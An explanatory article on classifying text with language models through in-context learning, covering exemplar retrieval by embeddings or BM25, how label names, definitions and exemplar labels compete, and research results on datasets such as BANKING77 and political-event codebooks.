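# Classifying text with a language model and retrieved examples, without fine-tuning

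## How a language model classifies from examples in its prompt

Text classification is the task of assigning a text to one of a fixed set of categories, or labels. For example, a bank may sort customers' messages by what each customer needs, and a political scientist may code each sentence of a party's platform by policy area. People have usually automated this work by collecting labelled texts and training a model on them. A large language model, which is a neural network built to predict how a text continues, can instead classify text using examples in its prompt. The user writes a prompt that contains instructions, a few texts with their correct labels and, at the end, an unlabelled text. The model continues the prompt with a label for that last text. In this process, called in-context learning, the model adapts to the task through its prompt alone, without any change to its weights, the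 numbers that training adjusts.

The labelled texts in the prompt are called exemplars (many papers write "demonstrations" or "shots"), and the unlabelled text to be classified is the query text. The exemplars can be the same for every query text, but they usually help more when they resemble it. A search procedure, the retriever, therefore ranks a larger collection of labelled texts, the exemplar pool, by similarity to the query text, and the highest-ranked texts go into the prompt. Classification from instructions and label names without exemplars is called zero-shot.

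### From pool to label

The first step takes place once, before any query text arrives. An encoder, a neural network usually much smaller than the language model, converts every text in the pool into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *In-Context Learning for Text Classification with Many Labels* (Milios, Reddy and Bahdanau, 2023) used an encoder called all-mpnet-base-v2, which has 110 million parameters and was already trained on more than a billion pairs of texts. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models label political texts, used the same encoder.

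Next, the encoder embeds the query text, and the retriever compares the result with every embedding in the pool. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers taken as arrows in space:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0. The retriever keeps the k pool texts with the highest scores.

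For example, BANKING77, introduced in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders* (Casanueva, Temcinas et al., 2020), is a dataset of 13,083 banking customer-service queries, each labeled with one of 77 customer intents. Some intents partly overlap, which makes the task harder. The standard split has 10,003 training queries, which can serve as the pool, and 3,080 test queries (*Learning to Select from Multiple Options*, 2022). Suppose a customer writes, "My card was due last Tuesday and there is still no sign of it." The table below uses real labels, from the list in *A Pointer Network-based Approach for Joint Extraction and Detection* (2024), but the texts are invented and the embeddings have only three numbers to make the arithmetic easy to check. The query's embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0).

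| Pool text | Label | Embedding | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| My new card still hasn't come. | card_arrival | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 |
| How long does a new card take to reach me? | card_delivery_estimate | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | 0.86 |
| I think someone has taken my card. | lost_or_stolen_card | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 |
| The cash machine won't read my card. | card_not_working | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 |

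Every arrow in the table has length 1, so the cosine of two arrows is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For the first row, it is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0 × 0 = 0.96. With k = 3, the first three texts become exemplars and the fourth stays in the pool.

The third step is to assemble the prompt. It might open with an instruction to choose one intent from a list, then give the 77 label names, the three exemplars with their labels, and the customer's message, followed by the word "Label:". Research prompts are longer but have a similar structure. Mishra and colleagues print one for classifying a sentence from the platform of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru. It contains 30 category definitions, the preceding sentence, eight exemplars in order of decreasing similarity, the sentence to classify, and a reminder to return only a label. The retriever selected the eight exemplars from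 a pool of 5,711 sentences. All eight mention Plaid Cymru by name, but they have six different labels. Similarity between texts is evidence that they share a category, but a retriever can also select texts that are similar in other ways.

Last comes the label. Write I for the instructions, e₁ to eₖ for the exemplars (each a text with its label), x for the query text and C for the set of possible labels. The predicted label ŷ is the one to which the language model gives the highest probability:

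ŷ = argmax over y in C of p(y | I, e₁, …, eₖ, x)

*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) defines the prediction this way, but without a separate symbol for instructions. Without the exemplars, the formula describes zero-shot classification. In the banking case, the model might give card_arrival a probability of 0.72, card_delivery_estimate 0.21 and lost_or_stolen_card 0.03, with the remaining 0.04 spread over the other 74 labels. The prediction is then card_arrival.

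The formula is awkward to apply directly. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the probability of a label name is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Long names therefore tend to score lower, and scoring dozens of names for each query text is slow. Milios and colleagues let the model write freely, embedded its output, and chose the label name with the closest embedding. Mishra and colleagues took the most probable token at each step and searched the output for a valid label. Both procedures can miss the label that the formula selects, and the second may find no valid label at all. On a task with 49 policy labels, 16.4% of the test outputs of Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, contained no valid label when the prompt held exemplars but no list of labels. With category definitions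 in the prompt, the share fell to 2.9%. Restricting the model's output to valid labels guarantees that the share is zero.

### Word overlap and the plain vote

Retrieval can also work without embeddings. BM25, a formula from search engines, ranks texts by the words they share with the query text, giving rare words more weight and adjusting for repeated words and text length. It would find "My new card still hasn't come" through "my", "card" and "still". It would give a score of zero to "Waiting ages for the plastic to turn up", which a good encoder should place close to the query text. Kweon, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* that off-the-shelf retrievers of both kinds are fast because they process the query text and the pool separately, but their rankings don't account for what the language model can already do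 without help.

After retrieval, the language model is in a sense optional. The k-nearest-neighbours method, which is much older than language models, predicts the most common label among the k most similar labelled texts. Using this method on the retrieved examples is called the nearest-neighbour vote. In the banking case, the vote is a three-way tie. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, break ties in favour of the most similar text's label, while Mishra and colleagues choose the label whose texts have the highest total similarity. Both rules give card_arrival here.

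### How the method developed

The name and the basic procedure became widely known in 2020 with GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it with as many exemplars as fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The window held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 exemplars on most tasks. They drew the exemplars at random from each task's training set. For multiple-choice tasks, they compared the probabilities of the options, usually per token so that longer options were not penalized.

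Choosing exemplars at random can make accuracy vary between runs. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-3 on a set of film-review sentences five times, changing only the randomly selected exemplars, and got accuracies of 94.6%, 95.0%, 95.8%, 93.9% and 86.9%. To fix this, they used the procedure described above, embedding the training set and each test text, then using the test text's nearest neighbours as exemplars. The same test text therefore always gets the same exemplars.

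Similarity is only a proxy for usefulness, so Rubin, Herzig and Berant (2021) tried to measure usefulness directly in *Learning To Retrieve Prompts for In-Context Learning*. For each training text, they retrieved 50 candidate exemplars with BM25 and used a language model to compute the probability of the correct output given each candidate and the text. They then trained a new retriever, using the five candidates that made the correct output most probable as positive examples and the bottom five as negative ones. The model's task was to translate requests such as "call Zoey's wife" into formal commands, not to choose among labels. The method can easily be adapted to classification, but these results do not show that it works there.

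Prompts had usually included at least one exemplar of every label, but with 77 or 150 labels these could fill the context window. Milios and colleagues instead built pools with five or ten texts per label and retrieved 20 exemplars for each query text, so each prompt left out most labels. Besides BANKING77, they used HWU64 and CLINC150, which have 64 intents across 21 domains and 150 across 10, according to *Example-Driven Intent Prediction with Observers* (2020). On BANKING77, with a pool of 770 texts, the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model classified 90.58% of the test queries correctly. The prompt did not need to include every label, provided that the retrieved exemplars included the right label or one close to it.

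### Scoring a classifier

The 90.58% figure is accuracy, the share of texts labeled correctly. Accuracy treats all errors alike, so when one label matters more than the other, researchers add measures that distinguish between types of error. *Seeing the Unseen* (Wu, Guo and Mi, 2026) classifies online posts and search-engine texts as illicit promotion or benign. For such a task, precision is the share of flagged texts that are illicit, recall is the share of illicit texts that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of benign texts that are flagged. F1 combines precision P and recall R into one number, 2PR / (P + R), which is high only when both are high.

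With 200 exemplars in the prompt, the classifier had a precision of 0.938, a recall of 0.947 and an F1 of 0.943, and it flagged 5.8% of the benign texts as illicit. A model trained briefly on 280 labelled texts had a higher recall, 0.99, but it flagged 71% of the benign texts. Its F1 was still 0.72, so F1 alone is a poor guide to how often such a classifier flags benign texts.

With more than two labels, each label has its own F1, and there are two common ways to average these scores. Macro F1 gives every label the same weight. Weighted F1 weights each label by the number of texts that carry it, so common labels dominate. The two averages can rank methods differently. Mishra and colleagues added retrieved exemplars to a prompt that defined categories for news reports of American protests. On the development set (the texts they had set aside for tuning), Mistral-7B's weighted F1 rose from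 0.639 to 0.691, while its macro F1 fell from 0.382 to 0.343. Rare labels seldom appeared among the retrieved exemplars, and they have little effect on weighted F1.

### What "no fine-tuning" leaves in place

Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on labelled texts for a particular task, which changes its weights. In full fine-tuning, every weight can change, and each task needs its own copy of the whole model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it, so a layer with input h computes W₀h + BAh. For a square matrix 12,288 wide, the width of GPT-3's layers, full fine-tuning adjusts about 151 million numbers, while low-rank adaptation with a rank of 4 (the narrow dimension of B and A) adjusts about 98,000.

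Every part of a classifier that works from its prompt alone has already been trained in some way. The language model has been pretrained on a large amount of text, and most models in use have also been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Instruction tuning matters for classification. When Wu and colleagues compared models from three families with and without it, using 32 retrieved exemplars, the instruction-tuned version had the higher F1 in every family. The retriever's encoder is pretrained too, and a retriever like the one Rubin and colleagues built also learns from labelled data for the task being performed. "No fine-tuning" therefore means that the language model has not been fine-tuned for the present task, and sometimes that the retriever has not been either.

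Someone still has to label the whole pool of texts, not only the few that appear in any one prompt, and labelling errors carry over into the examples drawn from the pool. Mishra and colleagues found 40 identical texts with conflicting labels in the training data for their protest reports.

People also choose the wording of the instructions, the encoder, the number of exemplars and the rule for getting a label from the model's output. They often use labelled texts to make these choices. Mishra and colleagues, for example, tried values of k up to 20 on development data and settled on 8, 10 and 20 for their three datasets. Labels can therefore influence a classifier without changing its weights, which bears on Wu and colleagues' claim that the method avoids overfitting by design.

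## Writing the instructions and naming the labels

A prompt can convey what a category means through its name, a written definition, and the labels on the exemplars. All three usually point to the same answer, so a correct prediction doesn't show which of them the model used. This matters when they conflict, as they can for "protest", an example from Halterman and Keith's *Codebook LLMs* (2024). The Crowd Counting Consortium, which records American protests, includes rallies in support of a person or an issue, while CAMEO, another widely used scheme, excludes gatherings in support of a person or a policy. A model that relies only on the name "protest" will label a supportive rally the same way for both projects, and will be wrong for one of them.

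### What to put in a definition

Such projects write down their rules in a codebook, a document with a definition of each category and rules for borderline cases. Halterman and Keith put whole codebooks into prompts, in a fixed format. Each entry gives the label, a short definition, notes on what the category includes and excludes, and sometimes an example that fits and one that does not. One of their codebooks, from BFRS, a dataset on political violence in Pakistan, defines a riot as a violent clash between sizeable groups, or a crowd that turns violent, provided that no state force takes part. If students fight the police, the label is VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION, which few readers would guess from the label names alone.

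Compared with the original codebooks, the format raised Mistral-7B's weighted F1 on two of the three datasets, from 0.44 to 0.53 on BFRS and from 0.51 to 0.65 on the Consortium's protest reports. On the third, party manifestos with 142 categories, scores stayed near 0.15.

Rules for borderline cases can help further. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters classify what one political actor did to another in a news report, using 15 labels. Average macro F1 was 0.457 with label names alone, 0.574 with short definitions, and 0.633 with added examples and rules. One rule, for instance, codes peacekeepers sent to help as AID rather than MOBILIZE. The full codebook helped less when the models only had to tell cooperation from conflict, a distinction the names already made clear, raising macro F1 from 0.893 to 0.914.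 Because the study added the examples and rules together, its results do not show which helped more.

Better scores do not prove that a model applies the codebook's rules. Halterman and Keith found that Mistral-7B did better on BFRS when given only the label names than when given names and one-sentence definitions. They also added an arbitrary rule to the codebook, that a category does not apply if the document discusses an elephant, and inserted a sentence about elephants into the documents. A model that follows the codebook should reject the category only when both additions are present, but Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly on this test. When He et al. reversed the order of the codebook entries, average accuracy rose only from 0.619 to 0.625, but 21.2% of the predictions changed.

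### An audit of definitions against names

Mishra and colleagues designed a more direct test, which makes the definitions and the names disagree. Suppose a codebook pairs each label ℓⱼ with a definition dⱼ. The audit moves every definition to a different label, giving the pairs

(ℓ_π(j), dⱼ), where π(j) ≠ j for every j

The definitions stay the same. If the definition of a riot now appears under ASSASSINATION, the model should label a report of a riot ASSASSINATION. A prediction of RIOT matches the dataset's original mapping instead. The model could also give a third label or no valid label.

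They ran the audit on Halterman and Keith's three datasets, after merging duplicate labels in the manifestos and keeping 49. For each dataset they used 1,000 texts and ten rearrangements, without exemplars. The table gives the average results for Mistral-7B, in percent.

| Dataset | Typical text | Labels | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original label | Another valid label | No valid label |
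|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC (American protests) | article, 444 words | 8 | 10.75 | 55.80 | 32.35 | 1.10 |
| BFRS (violence in Pakistan) | report, 27 words | 12 | 12.87 | 20.93 | 65.34 | 0.86 |
| Manifesto (party platforms) | sentence, 17 words | 49 | 3.24 | 30.25 | 57.94 | 8.57 |

On every dataset, the model kept the original label more often than it followed the moved definition. It followed the moved definition about as often as expected by chance. Picking labels at random would match it 12.5% of the time with 8 labels, 8.3% with 12 and 2.0% with 49.

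Mistral-7B did not ignore the definitions. Moving them to different labels changed its predictions, but mostly to labels that neither mapping supported. With the unaltered BFRS codebook and no exemplars, the model was often right, with a weighted F1 of 0.545 on the development set. After the definitions were moved, it gave the original label only about a fifth of the time.

Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, did somewhat better. In a smaller version of the audit, with 200 texts per dataset and one rearrangement, it followed the moved definition in 24.5% of cases on CCC, 24.5% on BFRS and none on Manifesto. It kept the original label in 57.0%, 45.0% and 49.5% of cases, respectively.

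Fine-tuning strengthened the original mapping. Mishra and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each dataset with low-rank adaptation, then repeated the audit. The share of original labels rose by 4.63 to 29.44 percentage points, and it rose for both models on every dataset under all ten rearrangements. The share of labels that followed the definitions fell on CCC for both models and rose reliably only for Llama on Manifesto, by 1.96 points. Fine-tuning also improved F1 under the normal codebook. A fine-tuned classifier can therefore become more accurate by learning how past annotators labelled texts, without getting better at applying the written rules.

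One objection is that the audit is unnatural. A careful person who saw a riot defined under the heading ASSASSINATION might suspect a mistake in the codebook. GPT-4 seems to have reacted similarly in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025), where it declined to answer when given incorrect definitions for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. The audit also moves whole categories, while a real revision usually shifts the boundary between two of them. It is best read as a stress test, and a low score does not mean that a model would fail to apply a modest change.

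Mohammadi and colleagues' own results are more mixed. They compared performance with correct definitions to the average over all the wrong arrangements, using a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. GPT-4's score fell from 0.83 to 0.74 on the sentence task, but from 0.35 to 0.17 on a task that sorted posts about mental health by aspects of well-being such as "social" or "physical". Definitions seem to matter more in specialised tasks, where the model's prior idea of a category is less reliable.

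### Meaningful names or neutral ones

If label names influence the model so strongly, an obvious remedy is to replace them with letters. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, tested this on invented customer-support tickets. The model had to choose between "escalate" and "hold", and the rule for choosing appeared only in the definitions. Mistral-7B was right 72.3% of the time with those names and 87.7% when the options were A and B.

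Replacing the label names with neutral ones lowered one model's accuracy from 83.3% to 79.1% on three ordinary tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The names carried useful information in those tasks. With letters as the ticket labels, Llama-3.1-8B gave the same answer 98.6% of the time. Neutral names are worth trying when a model could not infer the rule from the label's name, but they need testing on the model in question.

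Azizi and colleagues also found what caused the effect in a family of small models that choose among options without writing text. The software gave the models each option's name followed by its definition. When the researchers changed the code to pass only the definition, renaming the options no longer had any effect. The change raised the main model's accuracy on the tickets from 74.2% to 89.1% but lowered its accuracy on the ordinary tasks from 84.9% to 80.7%.

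A user can check whether label names influence the model's decision without any labelled texts. The user sends the same text and definitions twice, changing only the names, and compares which definition the model chooses each time. If the choices differ, the names are influencing the decision. Matching choices are reassuring only if the model can do the task, since a model that always picks the first option will also make the same choice twice.

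### When definitions and exemplar labels disagree

Exemplars also map texts to labels, as the definitions do. To compare the influence of the two mappings, Mishra and colleagues retrieved exemplars in the usual way, kept their texts fixed, and swapped two labels in each dataset, such as PROTEST and RALLY in CCC. They swapped the labels in the exemplars, in the definitions, or in both. The table shows weighted F1 on the test sets. In every column, a prediction counts as correct if it matches the definitions in the prompt.

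| Dataset, model | No swap | Exemplar labels swapped | Definitions swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC, Mistral-7B | 0.677 | 0.515 | 0.221 | 0.567 |
| CCC, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.639 | 0.566 | 0.279 | 0.597 |
| BFRS, Mistral-7B | 0.774 | 0.455 | 0.370 | 0.739 |
| BFRS, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.806 | 0.430 | 0.392 | 0.793 |
| Manifesto, Mistral-7B | 0.551 | 0.466 | 0.415 | 0.529 |
| Manifesto, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.570 | 0.543 | 0.433 | 0.563 |

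Scores are lowest in the "definitions swapped" column, where the familiar names and the exemplars both match the old mapping. Swapping the exemplar labels as well recovers most of the loss. The Manifesto scores change least, partly because only about 18% of its texts have either swapped label, compared with 51% in BFRS and 87% in CCC.

When every definition moved to a new label, relabelling the exemplars made a larger difference. Mistral-7B's weighted F1 against the new definitions was between 0.021 and 0.025 on the three datasets when the exemplars kept their original labels, and between 0.485 and 0.704 when they were relabelled. The instructions and the exemplar texts were the same in both cases.

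To separate the effect of the names from that of the exemplars, a further test replaced the familiar names with neutral identifiers while keeping the two definitions swapped. On CCC, F1 rose from 0.221 to 0.480 for Mistral-7B and from 0.279 to 0.454 for the larger Llama. On BFRS, the gains were only about 0.03. Names like "rally" and "march" evidently contributed a lot to the failure on CCC, while on BFRS the exemplar labels seem to have been enough to cause it.

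Correct definitions did little to offset wrong exemplar labels. Adding the original codebook to a prompt with swapped exemplar labels raised F1 by 0.005 to 0.048 in five of six comparisons and lowered it by 0.028 in the sixth.

### Random labels and reversed labels

These results seem to contradict a well-known finding from 2022. Min and colleagues tested six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 randomly drawn exemplars and replaced the exemplars' labels with random ones from the same set. Across 26 datasets, performance usually fell by no more than 5 percentage points, and by 2.6 points on average in classification. They concluded that exemplars help mainly by showing which labels exist, what the texts look like, and how to format an answer. When the models predicted the label directly, using random English words as labels lowered performance by 5 to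 16 points more than using random labels from the correct set.

Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a different mapping, because they follow no mapping. In a task with two labels, about half of them will be right by chance. Min and colleagues also tried exemplars whose labels were all wrong. The models they tested still did better than with no exemplars, but GPT-J lost almost 10 points in classification. Min and colleagues acknowledge that losses on some datasets were larger than the average, and that Kim and colleagues (2022) found a substantial drop with reversed labels.

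Consistently wrong labels had large effects in later experiments with newer models. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on eight tasks. Its average accuracy was 69.5% without examples, 79.3% with eight correctly labelled examples and 52.8% with eight whose labels were systematically swapped. On film reviews, swapping "positive" and "negative" reduced accuracy from 92.5% to 47.4%. A model that had fully adopted the swap would have scored close to zero, so both the examples and the ordinary meaning of the words influenced this model's answers.

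The set of labels shown in the examples also matters, as Min and colleagues found. According to *In-Context Fixation* (2026), accuracy falls to 12% or less when all the examples share one label. When the labels were nonsense words such as "foo" and "vex", models gave those words 42–67% of the probability.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) suggests how labels influence the model, describing a kind of lookup table in three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. At the position of each exemplar's label, the model stores the label's identity and information about the class of the text before it. It can then find the label that goes with texts like the query text. The same components appear in one family of models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the tendency to follow reversed labels varies within that range. Wei and colleagues (2023) had seen models follow reversed labels only at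 much larger sizes.

### Label names with two classes and with thirteen

Wu and colleagues found in their study of illicit promotion that the number of exemplars also affects whether a model accepts unfamiliar label names. They used two earlier collections, one of texts that promoters plant in search results by exploiting well-ranked websites, and one of Twitter posts advertising things such as drugs, gambling and weapons. The collections had different categories, which they merged into 12.

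They built two datasets from these. The binary one has 5,600 texts, half illicit and half benign, with equal numbers from each platform. They used 4,480 for training and as the exemplar pool, and 1,120 for testing. The other has 500 texts for each of the 12 illicit categories and 500 benign ones. About 68% of its texts are in Chinese and 20% in English. The equal class sizes make scores easy to compare, but they do not reflect how common illicit posts are on a real platform.

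With 32 labelled exemplars, Mistral-7B wrongly flagged 8% of benign texts. Without the labels, it wrongly flagged 42%, and its F1 was lower than with no exemplars. The unlabelled promotional texts apparently made the model more likely to classify the next one as illicit. Min and colleagues had also found that exemplars without labels were about as good as no exemplars, or worse.

They then varied the label names in the binary task, comparing "benign" and "illicit" with the same words reversed and with neutral symbols such as 0 and 1. The original names worked best with fewer than 16 exemplars. With 32 or more, the reversed and neutral names did about as well, or slightly better. This qualifies Krishna Kumar's conclusion that models of this size cannot learn reversed labels, since his prompts never had more than eight exemplars.

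With 13 classes, meaningful names beat neutral ones at every number of exemplars tested, probably because each class has so few exemplars. A prompt with 32 exemplars can show each label many times when there are two classes, but only two or three times when there are 13, and retrieval may leave some classes out. The model can still use the meaning of a name like "gambling" when no exemplar has that label. Clear, distinct names are therefore safer for tasks with many labels, unless the codebook gives a word something other than its ordinary meaning.

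### Revising a definition

When a codebook changes, it is easy to edit only the definition in the prompt and leave the labelled examples as they were. Suppose the BFRS researchers decide that crowds fighting the police should count as riots. They rewrite the two entries, but the pool still contains many reports of such clashes labelled VIOLENT_POLITICAL_DEMONSTRATION. The retriever will pick these reports when it is given a new one about a clash with police, so the prompt will contain the new rule alongside several examples of the old one. Mishra and colleagues' results suggest that the model will often follow the examples instead of the new rule.

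The pool therefore has to change with the definition. In the audit this was simple, because whole categories exchanged labels and a program could relabel the examples. Shifting a boundary takes more work, because the old label does not show which demonstrations involved a fight with the police, so someone has to reread the affected texts. If the name no longer fits the revised category, it should change too.

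After relabelling, it is worth rerunning the audit on affected texts kept out of the pool and counting how many predictions match the new rule, the old label or neither. Accuracy is likely to fall somewhat even when the definitions and exemplar labels agree. In ten of Mishra and colleagues' twelve comparisons, scores remained reliably below the original ones after both were swapped. If many predictions still match the old label, the researchers should check for unrevised exemplars in the pool and for a category name that still suggests the old rule.

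## Choosing which exemplars to retrieve

A pool of 1,000 labelled texts can fill a four-exemplar prompt in about 994 billion ways, counting order, which is too many to test. The simplest rule is to draw exemplars at random, and the most elaborate rules involve training extra models to evaluate the candidates. Plain similarity search takes little compute and often brings most of the improvement over random selection. The more elaborate rules typically add two or three points of accuracy.

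### Random or retrieved

Random selection takes no effort, but its results vary. *Data Curation Alone Can Stabilize In-context Learning* (Chang and Jia, 2022) tested GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on classifying film-review sentences as positive or negative, using 50 random sets of four exemplars. Accuracy averaged 77.8%, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, and the worst set gave 50.8%, close to chance.

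To fix this, they improved the pool and kept drawing from it at random. They ran the model on a small development set with many random prompts, and scored each of 1,000 labelled texts by the average accuracy of the prompts that contained it. The 20 best texts became the new pool. Across five tasks and two models, prompts drawn from those 20 texts were 7.7 points more accurate on average than prompts drawn from all 1,000. The scoring takes many runs of the model, but it happens only once, and a new query text requires no search. Random draws could still produce bad prompts, and GPT-J's worst prompt for separating subjective from objective sentences scored only 50.2%.

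Retrieval instead picks a new set for each query text. In *Learn to Select*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared the basic options on seven tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B and eight exemplars. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Random | BM25 | Nearest by embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (four news topics) | 68.12 | 75.77 | 75.71 |
| CR (customer reviews, two labels) | 92.82 | 93.62 | 93.62 |
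| SST-2 (film reviews, two labels) | 95.22 | 95.00 | 96.05 |
| SST-5 (film reviews, five labels) | 44.93 | 46.38 | 50.23 |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 73.95 | 90.85 | 92.45 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 76.41 | 79.08 | 80.01 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 82.87 | 82.67 | 82.76 |
| Average | 76.33 | 80.48 | 81.55 |

Embedding retrieval beat random selection by 5.2 points on average, but half of that gain came from Subj. It added less than a point on the two-label review tasks, where random exemplars already gave more than 92%, and nothing on QNLI.

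Using more exemplars can partly make up for choosing them badly. In Wu and colleagues' binary task, the gap between random and retrieved exemplars narrowed from about 32 exemplars onwards. With 13 classes, the gap stayed wide at every number of exemplars they tried. According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), researchers who use very large numbers of exemplars commonly pick them at random. The selection method proposed in that paper still improved on random choice in tests on nine datasets.

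### Word overlap or embeddings

BM25 needs no encoder, and a user can see which shared words put a text at the top. But both methods are fast, so the choice between them depends mainly on accuracy.

In the table above, embeddings beat BM25 by about one point on average. The two methods tie on AG News, perhaps because news topics have distinctive vocabularies, and embeddings lead by almost four points on SST-5. The gap was wider than the table's average when Milios and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 model 20 exemplars from a pool with ten texts per label. Accuracy on BANKING77 was 89.45% with embeddings and 84.90% with BM25, and on HWU64 it was 87.82% and 84.76%. Bank customers use words like "card" and "payment" for dozens of different intents, so shared words are weak evidence that two messages have the same intent.

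Kweon and colleagues found the largest gap when they tested Llama-3.1-8B on MNLI. The model scored 46.42% with random exemplars, 50.79% with BM25 and 66.25% with embeddings. Embeddings are therefore the safer default, provided the encoder supports the language of the texts. Wu and colleagues used a multilingual encoder on mostly Chinese texts and found embeddings as good as BM25 or slightly better.

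### Nearest overall or nearest within each label

A search over the whole pool may return eight exemplars with only two or three different labels. Searching each label's texts separately and taking the closest one or two from each ensures that the prompt includes examples of every label. Mishra and colleagues compared both approaches and random selection, using prompts that always contained the category definitions. The table gives weighted F1 on the test sets.

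| Exemplars | Manifesto, Mistral-7B | Manifesto, Llama-3.3-70B | BFRS, Mistral-7B | BFRS, Llama-3.3-70B | CCC, Mistral-7B | CCC, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.404 | 0.485 | 0.548 | 0.704 | 0.658 | 0.652 |
| Random | 0.396 | 0.490 | 0.635 | 0.732 | 0.615 | 0.610 |
| Random, balanced across labels | 0.382 | 0.481 | 0.623 | 0.703 | 0.659 | 0.646 |
| Nearest within each label | 0.513 | 0.527 | 0.719 | 0.767 | 0.668 | 0.644 |
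| Nearest overall | 0.551 | 0.570 | 0.774 | 0.806 | 0.677 | 0.639 |

On Manifesto and BFRS, retrieving the nearest exemplars overall gave the best scores for both models. Retrieving the nearest exemplars within each label did worse, even though it used more of them (98 against 8 on Manifesto, and 24 against 20 on BFRS). When both methods used 98 exemplars on Manifesto, Mistral-7B scored 0.543 with the nearest overall and 0.513 with the nearest within each label. With 24 exemplars each on BFRS, the scores were 0.782 and 0.719. On CCC, the two methods did not differ reliably.

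Random exemplars always gave lower scores than the nearest ones. Compared with a prompt without exemplars, they lowered both models' scores on CCC, made little difference on Manifesto and raised scores on BFRS. A model may learn something about how BFRS's annotators used their labels even from unrelated reports.

The within-label search is weak on Manifesto partly because it retrieves two exemplars for each of 49 labels, so at least 96 of the 98 have a different label from the text being classified. Every label also appears equally often, so label frequency doesn't help the model tell which labels are likely. When the retriever searches the whole pool, the most common label covers an average of 52.5% of the retrieved exemplars on Manifesto, 70.0% on CCC and 75.9% on BFRS. This search also retrieves closer texts, so the experiment cannot show how much of its advantage comes from the concentration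 of labels.

Searching the whole pool is more likely to miss the correct label when that label is rare. On the development sets, the correct label was among the retrieved exemplars for 84.1% of all Manifesto sentences, but for only 66% of those in the rarest third of categories. For CCC reports labelled DEMONSTRATION, the figure was 12%. Searching within each label guarantees an exemplar for every rare category, though that exemplar may be irrelevant.

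Some of the gain on Manifesto also came from retrieving exemplars from the query sentence's own manifesto. When Mishra and colleagues excluded these, Mistral-7B's score with the nearest exemplars fell from 0.551 to 0.483, still well above the score with random exemplars.

### Tens of thousands of labels

With enough labels, neither search is practical. ESCO, a European list of skills and occupations, has about 13,900 entries, and few projects have a labelled text for each. D'Oosterlinck, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning for Extreme Multi-Label Classification*, therefore retrieve candidate labels instead of exemplars. Their method, Infer-Retrieve-Rank, has three steps:

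1. A language model reads the text and guesses suitable terms in its own words. For a job advertisement that asks for someone to "keep our client records in order", it might write "data entry".
2. An encoder finds the official label names closest to those guesses.
3. A second language model picks and ranks the labels that fit the text.

Both language models have the same few exemplars in their prompts for every query text. A program generates these exemplars from 10 unlabelled texts and uses about 50 labelled texts to choose the best set. This takes roughly 1,500 model calls for each dataset. Afterwards, each new text needs one call to each language model and one to the encoder.

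The researchers tested Infer-Retrieve-Rank on three sets of job advertisements. A text can have several correct labels, and the score is essentially the share of them that appear in a system's top ten predictions. Infer-Retrieve-Rank scored 65.76%, 70.23% and 65.17%, while the best fine-tuned systems, trained on at least 138,000 examples, scored 61.02%, 68.94% and 62.55%. When only the top five predictions counted, the fine-tuned systems scored slightly higher on two of the three sets.

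The method did worse on biomedical papers, which it had to match to about 24,300 standard terms for drug reactions. It scored 27.67%, while a system fine-tuned on about 11,500 examples scored 46.84%. These papers are long and mention many medical conditions that are not side effects of a drug. Searching for the label names closest to the whole paper scored only 11.71%, so the guessing and ranking steps helped.

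### A general-purpose retriever or a trained one

Further training can make an encoder place texts with the same label close together. Milios and colleagues trained their encoder for 5 to 10 minutes on pairs of texts with the same or different labels. The nearest text then had the same label as the query text more often, by 2.0 to 7.6 percentage points on the three intent datasets.

The language models gained less from the trained retriever. With it, LLaMA 65B's accuracy fell by 1.79 points on BANKING77 and rose by 0.06 on HWU64 and 1.16 on CLINC150. Perhaps a strong model given 20 exemplars can find the useful ones itself, even when the retriever has not ranked them well.

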